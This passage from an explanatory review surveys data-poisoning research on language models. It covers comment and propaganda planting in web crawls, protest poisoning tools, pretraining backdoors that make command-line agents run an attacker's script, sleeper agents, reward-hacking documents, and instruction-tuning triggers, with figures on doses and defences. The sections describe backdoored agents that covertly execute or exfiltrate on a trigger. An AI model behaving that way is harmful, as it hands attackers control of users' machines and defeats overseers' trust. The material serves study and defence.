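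They also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. This comparison is shaky because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and only for an attacker who tries every one of them, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus.

Graf and colleagues found that adverts don't work as a way to plant text, although anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page's source code without running its scripts, and most adverts appear only when a script runs. Among more than a million advert slots in stored pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advert. When the team reloaded 10,000 pages with scripts running, most of the adverts appeared, but about three quarters of the slots were frames served from another site, whose contents the scraper couldn't read. The few slots with readable text held Google's automatic suggestions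 or stray code, and nothing written by an advertiser.

### Whether 250 comments are worth 250 documents

Graf and colleagues take their target of 250 pages from the 250-document experiment, but their planted comments average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 poisoned tokens, 3% of the total in the experiment. Matching that total would take about 8,400 comments and attempts on more than six million pages. It isn't clear whether the number of documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters more for a backdoor, so 190,000 attempts is best treated as a minimum.

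The payloads also differ. The inclusion estimate is for fluent comments about companies, whereas the 250 documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, and gibberish is easier to remove. Some developers clean up web text before training by having a language model paraphrase it. Graf and colleagues tested this step on four kinds of poison, using pages that had already passed every filter. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of the pages, and text that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. For poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. Without its trigger, the text can't plant a backdoor. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65% of pages. Paraphrasing therefore works well against the attack in the 250-document experiment but poorly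 against propaganda.

### What planted opinions did to the trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted opinions change a model by training five models from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on Dolma 3 web text mixed with small amounts of poison. They compared pairs of answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the company promoted in the planted text. Models trained without the poison score a little over 50%.

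In the smallest model, the shift grew with the poisoned share of the corpus. Within one corpus, the amount of poison rises with the share, so this result doesn't show which of them matters. Comparing model sizes helps separate the two, because each larger model had a larger corpus. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% trained on similar amounts of planted text, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, although the shares differed tenfold. Before instruction tuning, the amount therefore seems to matter more than the share, even in an attack without a trigger, though the larger model may have learned more from each example. At 50 tokens a comment, either amount would take more than 5,000 comments, and at the 0.13% rate an attacker would have to try about four million pages to plant them.

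The team then instruction-tuned each model on clean data. The table shows how much higher each model with 0.1% of its pretraining tokens poisoned scored than a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
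| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining planted the preference equally well in models of every size, but instruction tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The shift left in the two largest is probably close to noise. At 1.3 billion parameters, the models trained with a tenth as much poison kept a slightly larger shift (3.3 points), and comments written without question-and-answer labels left none. The models are tiny by current standards, but if the trend continues, a few scattered comments would have little effect on a finished commercial assistant. The test also measures only which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and a model can slightly favor one brand without recommending it.

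Developers could still block much of this route. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software remove comments or filter them separately from the article, and that developers compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there, such as requiring an account to post, would protect much of the web.

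### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots by flooding the web is the Pravda network, a group of sites, unrelated to the newspaper, that republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet the site that The Decoder checked had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were intended for machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes this only as a "potential intent".

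Evidence of intent is firmer for a different Russian operation, the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its documents. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary, they include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plan isn't evidence that the training worked.

Pravda's pages have reached the raw material for training corpora. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found 37 English-language articles from the network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). A single monthly crawl holds around two billion pages, so even 40,000 in one crawl would be 0.002%. Counts for the network in other datasets should be read with care. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi matched 306 domains and found nearly 22,000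 documents in the "high-quality" part of Nemotron, a training set from NVIDIA. But the yearly counts start in 2013, a decade before the network's English site, and Brandizzi rated only 2.68% of the matched web pages as hardcore propaganda.

It is harder to establish whether any of this changed a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue word for word. This test couldn't work for Pravda, because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023. The model did reproduce most of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about alleged biological laboratories, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl held only pages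 without the article text for a Chinese network whose sites load their text by script, the same obstacle that adverts face. A model that has memorised an article also won't necessarily endorse it when asked about the subject.

Most of the public alarm came from tests of finished chatbots, which may have picked up a planted claim in training or from a web search. How soon the claim appears after it is planted can show which. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who posted an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and saw Google's Gemini app repeat it within 24 hours. Despite the title, Gemini must have found the ranking through live search, because nobody retrains a large model in a day.

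NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. The text describes the network as infiltrating "retrieved data" and flooding search results, although the headline suggests that the falsehoods are in the models themselves.

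*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, disputes the finding. In April 2025, its researchers tested four chatbots with 13 prompts from locations in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. The researchers fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics that reliable outlets haven't covered, because almost all of the citations came from narrow questions about such topics.

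That explains the citations well, but it doesn't rule out grooming. Links to Pravda pages come from search, while a claim absorbed in training could appear without a link, so link counts are weak evidence about training. Filling a data void with false pages is also an effective strategy for a propagandist.

In late 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026, *LLM grooming, measured*) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for 1% of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions accounted for most of the rest. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

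The highest figure comes from questions chosen to be hard. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used questions about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and almost nowhere else. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral stated it as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. After GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search, the number of test answers in which those sites appeared fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers as before agreed with the claim (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to prove much, but the result could mean that the claims had spread to unblocked sites.

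None of these audits measured an effect of Pravda articles on a model's training. Research on Chinese state media comes much closer to showing that such an effect is possible. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an open training corpus with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found long shared passages in 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mention certain political leaders or institutions. They then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on 6,400 of the scripted articles. Even after ordinary English post-training, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Unscripted Chinese news on the same events had a weaker effect. The scripted articles were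 far more concentrated than they would be in any real corpus. The researchers think the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional, but their results could encourage propagandists to attempt it deliberately.

A developer can exclude planted text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network, and believed they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way. A domain list won't catch the same claims on other sites, which could be a large gap, since only 12% of the matching Chinese documents came from known government or news domains.

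### Protest poisoning

Some people poison training data openly because they object to AI companies taking their work or to the technology itself. Artists were among the first to do so. Nightshade, a tool from academic researchers, alters a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead an image generator trained on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites its designers' finding that fewer than 100 such pictures can corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, draws for a given prompt. Users downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. The paper also cites follow-up work which found that the protection such tools offer weakens when developers adapt their training or simply upscale the pictures first.

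For text and code, the best-known campaign is Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026. It gives crawlers readable text and code with deliberate mistakes. Futurism reports, citing a source who spoke to The Register, that its members work at major American AI companies. Other protesters run "tarpits", programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages.

Zhang and colleagues read discussions in 25 Reddit communities and tracked the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions they identified involved this kind of data poisoning, despite the publicity. But they found 564 distinct documents from three of the tools' web addresses in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

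They also ran the tools' output through public cleaning software. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed the cleaning steps developed for the StarCoder2 code models, compared with 95.0% of genuine code from GitHub. These steps check a file's format, not whether the code works. Only 16.4% of tarpit text got through in its original form.

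The 564 documents aren't comparable to the 250-document threshold, because those 250 documents all taught one response to one trigger, while the protest pages contain assorted errors that far more correct text contradicts. The crawl figures show that the pages reached a dataset, but they don't include any measured change in a model, through training or search.

If these campaigns ever damage a model, it may be one their supporters didn't mean to target. DFRLab expects smaller developers and makers of open models to rely more on public archives and to filter them less strictly, and FineWeb is the kind of dataset they use. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises a similar worry about hospitals and banks, whose specialised systems often train on narrower data with fewer checks.

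## Pretraining poison that makes an agent run an attacker's command

Poisoning is more dangerous when the model is an agent, because software carries out what the model writes. When a poisoned model only produces gibberish or slightly favors one company, a person still reads the output and decides what to do with it, which limits the harm. An agent that works in a command line can install programs and move or delete files, so an attacker who controls one of its commands may be able to take over the machine. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned web text can plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command, and that the backdoor can survive all the clean training that follows.

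### Earlier backdoors and the training that followed

Two studies from 2024 had already tested whether later training removes the effects of poisoning, and their results partly disagreed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, then applied clean instruction tuning and DPO. They tested four kinds of poison separately. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over a rival, or a false claim over a true one.

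Every poison except the harmful-request one still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it persisted when the poison made up only 0.001% of tokens. Models with the harmful-request poison were about as safe as clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only 5% of the usual pretraining for their design, were too weak to learn the pattern. Safety training, which pairs harmful requests with safe replies, may also have worked directly against the poison.

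Earlier that year, Hubinger and colleagues had reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training does not remove such backdoors. They fine-tuned models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to write insecure code or repeat a hostile sentence. The backdoors remained after reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise that behaviour. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, and an outsider may never get access at that stage.

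The result was also hard to reproduce. The replication in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* used five versions of the hostile-sentence backdoor in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly removed four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. The fifth version resisted both methods. Yet ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that other groups had built. Whether a backdoor lasts seems to depend heavily on how it was planted, even on the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters.

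### From web text to a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text, so the attack did not require access to later training data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens in the main runs. They then used clean data for instruction tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work, followed by DPO on 9,369 pairs of replies about safety and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose answers a program can check.

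The payload was one fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can put anything in that script, so the backdoor gives them control over whatever the agent's user account can reach.

The team compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstration-based documents look like transcripts of a user talking to an agent, with the trigger in the request and the command in the reply. Declaration-based documents state the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. A harmless analogue is teaching a model that an invented printer starts only with its lid open. A demonstration-based document would show a customer asking for help and an assistant replying "open the lid", while a declaration-based one might be a product review that mentions the lid in passing. The review would look much more like the rest of the web, so it would be harder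 for a filter to detect.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string that the agent reads during an unrelated task, for example in a support ticket, chat message or log. As in prompt injection, an attacker has to put the string there, but it contains no instruction and has an effect only because of the poison. The second was a common kind of file path that could well exist on the victim's machine. A user who mentions such a path in a request sets off the backdoor by accident, so the attacker needs no contact with the victim.

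### Thirty-two attempts or one

The researchers tested the rare string on 1,000 harmless command-line tasks and the ordinary trigger on 995 requests for help with setting something up. They let each model answer every prompt 32 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Write $s_{ij}=1$ if attempt $j$ on prompt $i$ contains the attacker's command and $s_{ij}=0$ if it doesn't. The two scores over $N$ prompts are then

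$$\text{Pass@32} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{32N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{32} s_{ij}$$

Pass@32 counts a prompt as a success if any of its 32 attempts contains the command. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt does. Both are measured by searching the model's text for the command, without running it. In a sample from the stated-rule runs, a second language model judged that 98.5% of the commands that followed the ordinary trigger, and 93.7% of those that followed the rare one, would have worked if pasted into a command line.

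The table gives the scores after all training at the 0.1% dose, as averages over three runs.

| Model | Trigger | Stated rule, Pass@32 | Stated rule, Pass@1 | Imitation, Pass@32 | Imitation, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | ordinary | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | rare | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | ordinary | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | rare | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
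| 0.6 billion | ordinary | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | rare | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pass@1 measures the risk to a user who makes one request, and it is still about a half for the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Pass@32 better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

The rare trigger also worked on only some prompts. In one run of the largest model, Pass@1 was 3.96% and Pass@32 was 20.0%, so the command never appeared in 32 attempts for four fifths of the prompts, and it appeared in about one attempt in five for the rest. If every prompt had the same 3.96% chance on each attempt, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once. The backdoor therefore seems to work on a few tasks and stay inactive on most, and repeating a request would help an attacker less than the single-attempt rate might suggest.

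The two triggers were tested on different tasks, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% can't be attributed to the triggers alone. The ordinary trigger came with setup requests, for which downloading and running a script is a natural answer. The rare string came with unrelated tasks, such as searching files or reading logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The model therefore had to abandon the user's request to write the attacker's command. A rare string in a setup request might have worked much more often, but the researchers didn't report that combination.

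The ordinary trigger also works with paths that don't appear in the poisoned documents. On 982 such paths, the largest model's Pass@32 after instruction tuning was 92.0%, compared with 92.2% on paths it had seen in training. The model had learned the general kind of path, so an attacker wouldn't need to guess the exact paths on a victim's disk.

Models trained on unpoisoned text never produced the attacker's command, at any size or stage. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line prompts. On the rare-string test's tasks with the string removed, the stated-rule models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models also matched the unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks and command-line accuracy.

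### Clean training that brought the backdoor out

Clean instruction tuning made the stated-rule poison attack look stronger. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's Pass@32 averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After instruction tuning, the average was 92.0%. This is probably because a freshly pretrained model doesn't yet respond to requests as an agent would, so the planted rule has little opportunity to affect a command. A company that checked the base model for backdoors could therefore miss one that appears after its own clean training.

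The later stages hardly changed this score, which was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning had little effect, but on a different attack, in which the attacker supplies a finished model with a backdoor and a developer adapts it with clean data. Adapting someone else's model is common. According to the paper, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The paper's backdoor makes a coding agent upload a file of secrets. Clean instruction tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%.

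So instruction tuning eroded one backdoor and brought out the other. One plausible reason is that Zhan and colleagues planted theirs with agent transcripts, the same kind of text as the developer's clean examples, so the clean examples could counteract it directly. Reinforcement learning in both studies rewarded the agent for solving ordinary tasks that didn't involve the trigger, so it did little to penalise the planted command.

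### Why a stated rule lasts longer

Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitation document teaches the model a pattern of response, which is to follow the trigger with the command, while a stated rule teaches something more like a belief about the world. Clean post-training overwrites the pattern with many thousands of similar conversations that have ordinary replies. But none of those examples contradicts the planted fact, so the model can still draw on it when choosing a command. The researchers offer this as one possible explanation and didn't test it directly.

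Other work makes this attack plausible. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on invented documents that presented false facts as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Afterwards, a model used the wrong temperature to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and models mostly stuck to the false facts when another model argued against them. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. A made-up link between a file path and a setup command doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so it should be among the easier facts to plant.

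However, two studies of documents that describe how AI systems behave found that later training removed much of the documents' effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues, a separate team at Anthropic, trained models on text that depicts Claude as prone to gaming its scoring but never demonstrates it. The rate of such behaviour in one model rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects but left weaker ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test, in which a model about the size of its o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The difference between the good and bad versions mostly disappeared after further training in reasoning, except on questions close to the documents.

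Those documents were meant to change a general tendency, which applies to almost every answer, so later training constantly affects it. A rule tied to particular file paths seldom comes up in clean data. That would explain why the effect of the same kind of descriptive text fades in one case and lasts in the other, though nobody has compared the two in one experiment.

The explanation also has to fit the 2024 results of Zhang and colleagues. All their poison imitated conversations, in chat formats that differed from the one their models later learned, and most of it survived post-training. Imitated conversation can evidently last when the payload is as simple as gibberish or a copied prompt. It did badly when the payload was a specific command, for which clean post-training supplies thousands of competing examples.

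### Smaller doses

The main dose, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, is about 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tested whether smaller doses would work, mostly with the stated rule and the rare trigger. They had only enough computing power for one run per setting, and some of the smaller models were trained on proportionally smaller corpora.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
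|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

The 1.4% rate from 2,500 documents is a real effect, since the same model never wrote the command on those tasks without the trigger. But it is very small, corresponding to 14 of the 1,000 prompts and about 22 of 32,000 attempts. Using twenty times as many documents did not raise the rate, which the researchers attribute to noise between runs.

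The three runs with 50,000 documents are just as erratic, at 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, middle and large models. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the corpus predicts that order. In the main runs, with the ordinary trigger and the full dose, the middle model's Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across random seeds, so a single run at a low dose is weak evidence of that dose's effect.

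Planting a command is much harder than planting gibberish, but document counts exaggerate the difference. Hu and colleagues' attack failed with 250 documents, the number that worked in the well-known gibberish experiment, but the gibberish documents were about eight times as long. Hu and colleagues' 250 documents hold only about 50,000 tokens. Their 2,500-document run, which barely worked, is closer to the gibberish experiment in tokens.

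The ordinary trigger gave by far the best results at 4 billion parameters, but the team tested it at that size with only two doses, about 500,000 documents and 250 documents. The smaller dose had a 0.0% success rate, as did 2,500 documents with the ordinary trigger in the two smaller models. The tests don't show how many documents, between 250 and 500,000, the largest model would need before it began to obey the planted rule, and the attack's practicality depends on that number.

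Half a million documents would be a lot for an outsider to place. Zhang and colleagues argued that poisoning 0.1% was realistic because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their corpus, and well-timed edits to it could have poisoned about 0.27% of the corpus. That argument is weaker for Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is so small that even controlling every article would fall short of 0.1%, unless the articles are much longer than the average page. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, placing 500,000 poisoned pages would take about 385 million attempts, and placing 2,500 would take nearly two million.

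### How far the result carries

Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size for both triggers, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is steep, but it comes from only three sizes, and all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The smallest model therefore trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, against the usual 20, so the models differed in how thoroughly they were trained as well as in size. In the low-dose runs, where each model's corpus was scaled to its size, success no longer rose steadily with size, but those were single runs and noisy.

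The clean training was also lighter than commercial training. The safety pairs concerned harmful conversations, and the reinforcement learning covered 200 single-turn tasks, whereas commercial agents work through long sequences of steps. Some developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and it is unknown how that stage affects planted rules. Because nobody can guarantee that web data is clean, Hu and colleagues think that checking an agent's commands before they run is the more practical defence.

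The payload was a fixed string, probably the easiest kind of action to plant and to look for afterwards. The team didn't try commands that adapt to the machine, or a coding agent that adds a subtle security hole suited to each program it edits. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the behavior persisted through safety training, but they planted it by fine-tuning, with far more control over the data than someone posting on the web would have.

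## Poisoned examples in instruction tuning

An attacker who can get text into the instruction-tuning data needs far less of it than one who can only post on web pages, partly because the model usually trains on each example several times. Getting access is the hard part, though it was once fairly easy. In the early 2020s, the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions invited anyone to submit tasks, and OpenAI trained its models partly on customers' prompts. Most of the basic attacks date from 2023 and targeted models that are small and old by today's standards, but newer studies mostly refine the same few designs.

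### A phrase that changes untouched tasks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made a chosen phrase shift a model's answers even on tasks that had not been poisoned. They fine-tuned T5, an open model from Google, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained it on around 500 examples from each of ten datasets, five for classifying texts as positive or negative and five for detecting toxic comments. Their phrase was the name of a film character. They took negative texts that mentioned the name, labelled them positive, and spread them over five of the ten datasets.

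They tested the attack by inserting the name into negative texts from thirteen datasets that had not appeared in training. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of these texts positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the model labelling positive texts that contained the name as negative 81% of the time. It could also make the model treat a plainly insulting phrase as positive.

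The name's effect spreads to other tasks because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. If the training data pairs the name with good labels in both film reviews and comment moderation, the model can fit both with a single rule, that the name means something good. That rule then applies to any task with good and bad answers.

Another experiment by Wan and colleagues shows how much the attack depends on the variety of poisoned tasks. They tried to make the model fail on any task, using 756 training tasks and 119 held-out tasks from different categories. The poisoned answers repeated the phrase. They always used 756 poisoned examples and varied only the number of tasks these were spread across. The table gives the drop in score on the held-out tasks after they inserted the phrase. A clean model also loses 8.1 points, because changing a name in a text makes some of the reference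 answers wrong.

| Tasks sharing the poison | Drop in score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 points |

With two poisoned tasks, a rule that covers only those two explains the data as well as a general one, so training does little to make the model generalise. With 36, the general rule is probably simpler than one that covers only those tasks. However, the model often returned a single character or nothing instead of repeating the phrase as the attackers had trained it to do. Its answers averaged two characters, compared with 28 for the reference answers.

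### Poison with correct labels

A reader can easily spot a hateful comment labelled as harmless, so Wan and colleagues also tried an attack in which every label was correct and the poison consisted of positive texts that mentioned the phrase. This attack was weaker but still effective. The mislabelling rate was 55.6% with 100 poisoned examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. The smallest model reached only 24.8%.

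They explain how correct examples can mislead by means of a much simpler model, a classifier that gives each word or phrase a weight and adds the weights up. It turns the total into a probability $p$ that the text is positive. If $x_T$ is the number of times the phrase appears and $w_T$ is its weight, the gradient for a text with a positive label is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,(1-p)$$

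where $L$ is the usual cost, $-\log p$. A training step moves the weight up in proportion to $x_T(1-p)$. If the classifier already gives a glowing review a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01 for each mention of the phrase. If the review is only mildly positive and the classifier gives it 0.2, the push is 0.8, or eighty times as strong. The effective examples are therefore true positives that the model misreads, and the phrase gets the credit for the correction. Language models are far more complicated than this, but examples chosen with the formula in mind did spread the effect more evenly over different tasks. In a test with wrong labels, they mislabelled 70.7% of held-out toxic comments, against 37.7% for randomly chosen examples, although the random ones did better on sentiment.

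### What the defences cost

The same formula suggests a way to find the poisoned examples. An example with a large $1-p$ also has a high loss, so Wan and colleagues trained a model briefly, ranked all the examples by loss and removed those with the highest. They also tried training for less time or in smaller steps, because the poisoned examples are outliers, which the model learns more slowly than the rest. The table shows how each method affected the attack with 100 wrongly labelled examples.

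| Defence | Triggered texts mislabelled | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | none |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest cost | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes through the data instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Each of these defenses has a significant drawback, which a developer would have to accept without knowing whether the data held any poison. The filter also depends on how long the model used to rank the examples has trained. With a model that had made two passes over the data, removing the top-ranked 6.3% of examples caught half the poisoned ones. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples and their loss was no longer unusually high, so catching half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

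Using a smaller model is another option, but it does not reliably help, and smaller models are generally worse at everything else. The 770-million-parameter version mislabelled less than half as many triggered texts as the 3-billion one, but in the attack on arbitrary tasks the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0.

### The instruction as the trigger

Wan and colleagues put the trigger in the text that the model has to process. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instruction, such as the question asking whether a film review is positive. They reworded it in a small share of the examples, as low as 1%, and chose only examples that already had the label they wanted. A human checker would see a sensible question with a correct answer, but the model learned to associate the new wording with that label, whatever the text.

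Xu and colleagues measured the attack success rate on test texts whose true label differed from the attacker's target label. On FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, it was 99.3% for film reviews, 94.5% for hate speech, 88.5% for emotions in tweets and 99.1% for types of question. The paper claims over 90% across four datasets, which is true of the average, 95.4%, but not of the tweets. The best of five older attacks, all of which altered the texts, averaged 46.0%. Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes the difference, because it trains a model to attend closely to instructions.

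The backdoor also transferred to other datasets. An instruction written for film reviews triggered the planted label on the other three datasets, and the poisoned models gave their planted answers on fifteen more. Xu and colleagues then trained each poisoned model on clean data from a different dataset and report no significant decrease in the attack's success rate, which slightly overstates how well the backdoor survived. The rate stayed above 97% in eight of the twelve combinations, but it was between 74% and 85% in the other four, one of which had started at 99.3%.

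Poisoning worked less well on the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which had already gone through RLHF, than on the base version (45.6% against 83.3% for hate speech). Because the poisoning came after RLHF, this is weak evidence about whether preference training removes an existing backdoor. Putting a few correctly solved examples in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate on the chat model further, to 28.5% for hate speech and 10.4% for tweets.

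### Adverts, refusals and hidden orders

An attacker may not want a trigger. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model promote a brand in its ordinary answers or refuse reasonable requests with a plausible excuse. They took everyday instructions from a set of 52,000 and had another language model write answers with the desired slant. They then trained the model on the original instructions paired with these answers, so nothing in the data revealed the purpose. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of the set, or 520 to 5,200 examples.

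The models mentioned the brand more often as the amount of poisoned data grew, even though people wrote the test questions and a machine wrote the training questions. The quality of the writing barely changed. The largest model scored 0.68 when trained on clean data and 0.66 when a tenth of its data was poisoned, on a measure of how well an answer relates to its question. Of the several things the attack tried to promote, it worked best for an invented brand. It used at least five times as many poisoned examples as the 100 that Wan and colleagues needed.

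Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, restricted the slant to one topic. On that topic, the model should behave as though a hidden instruction stood at the end of every request. They define the poisoned model $M$ as

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in X_t\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

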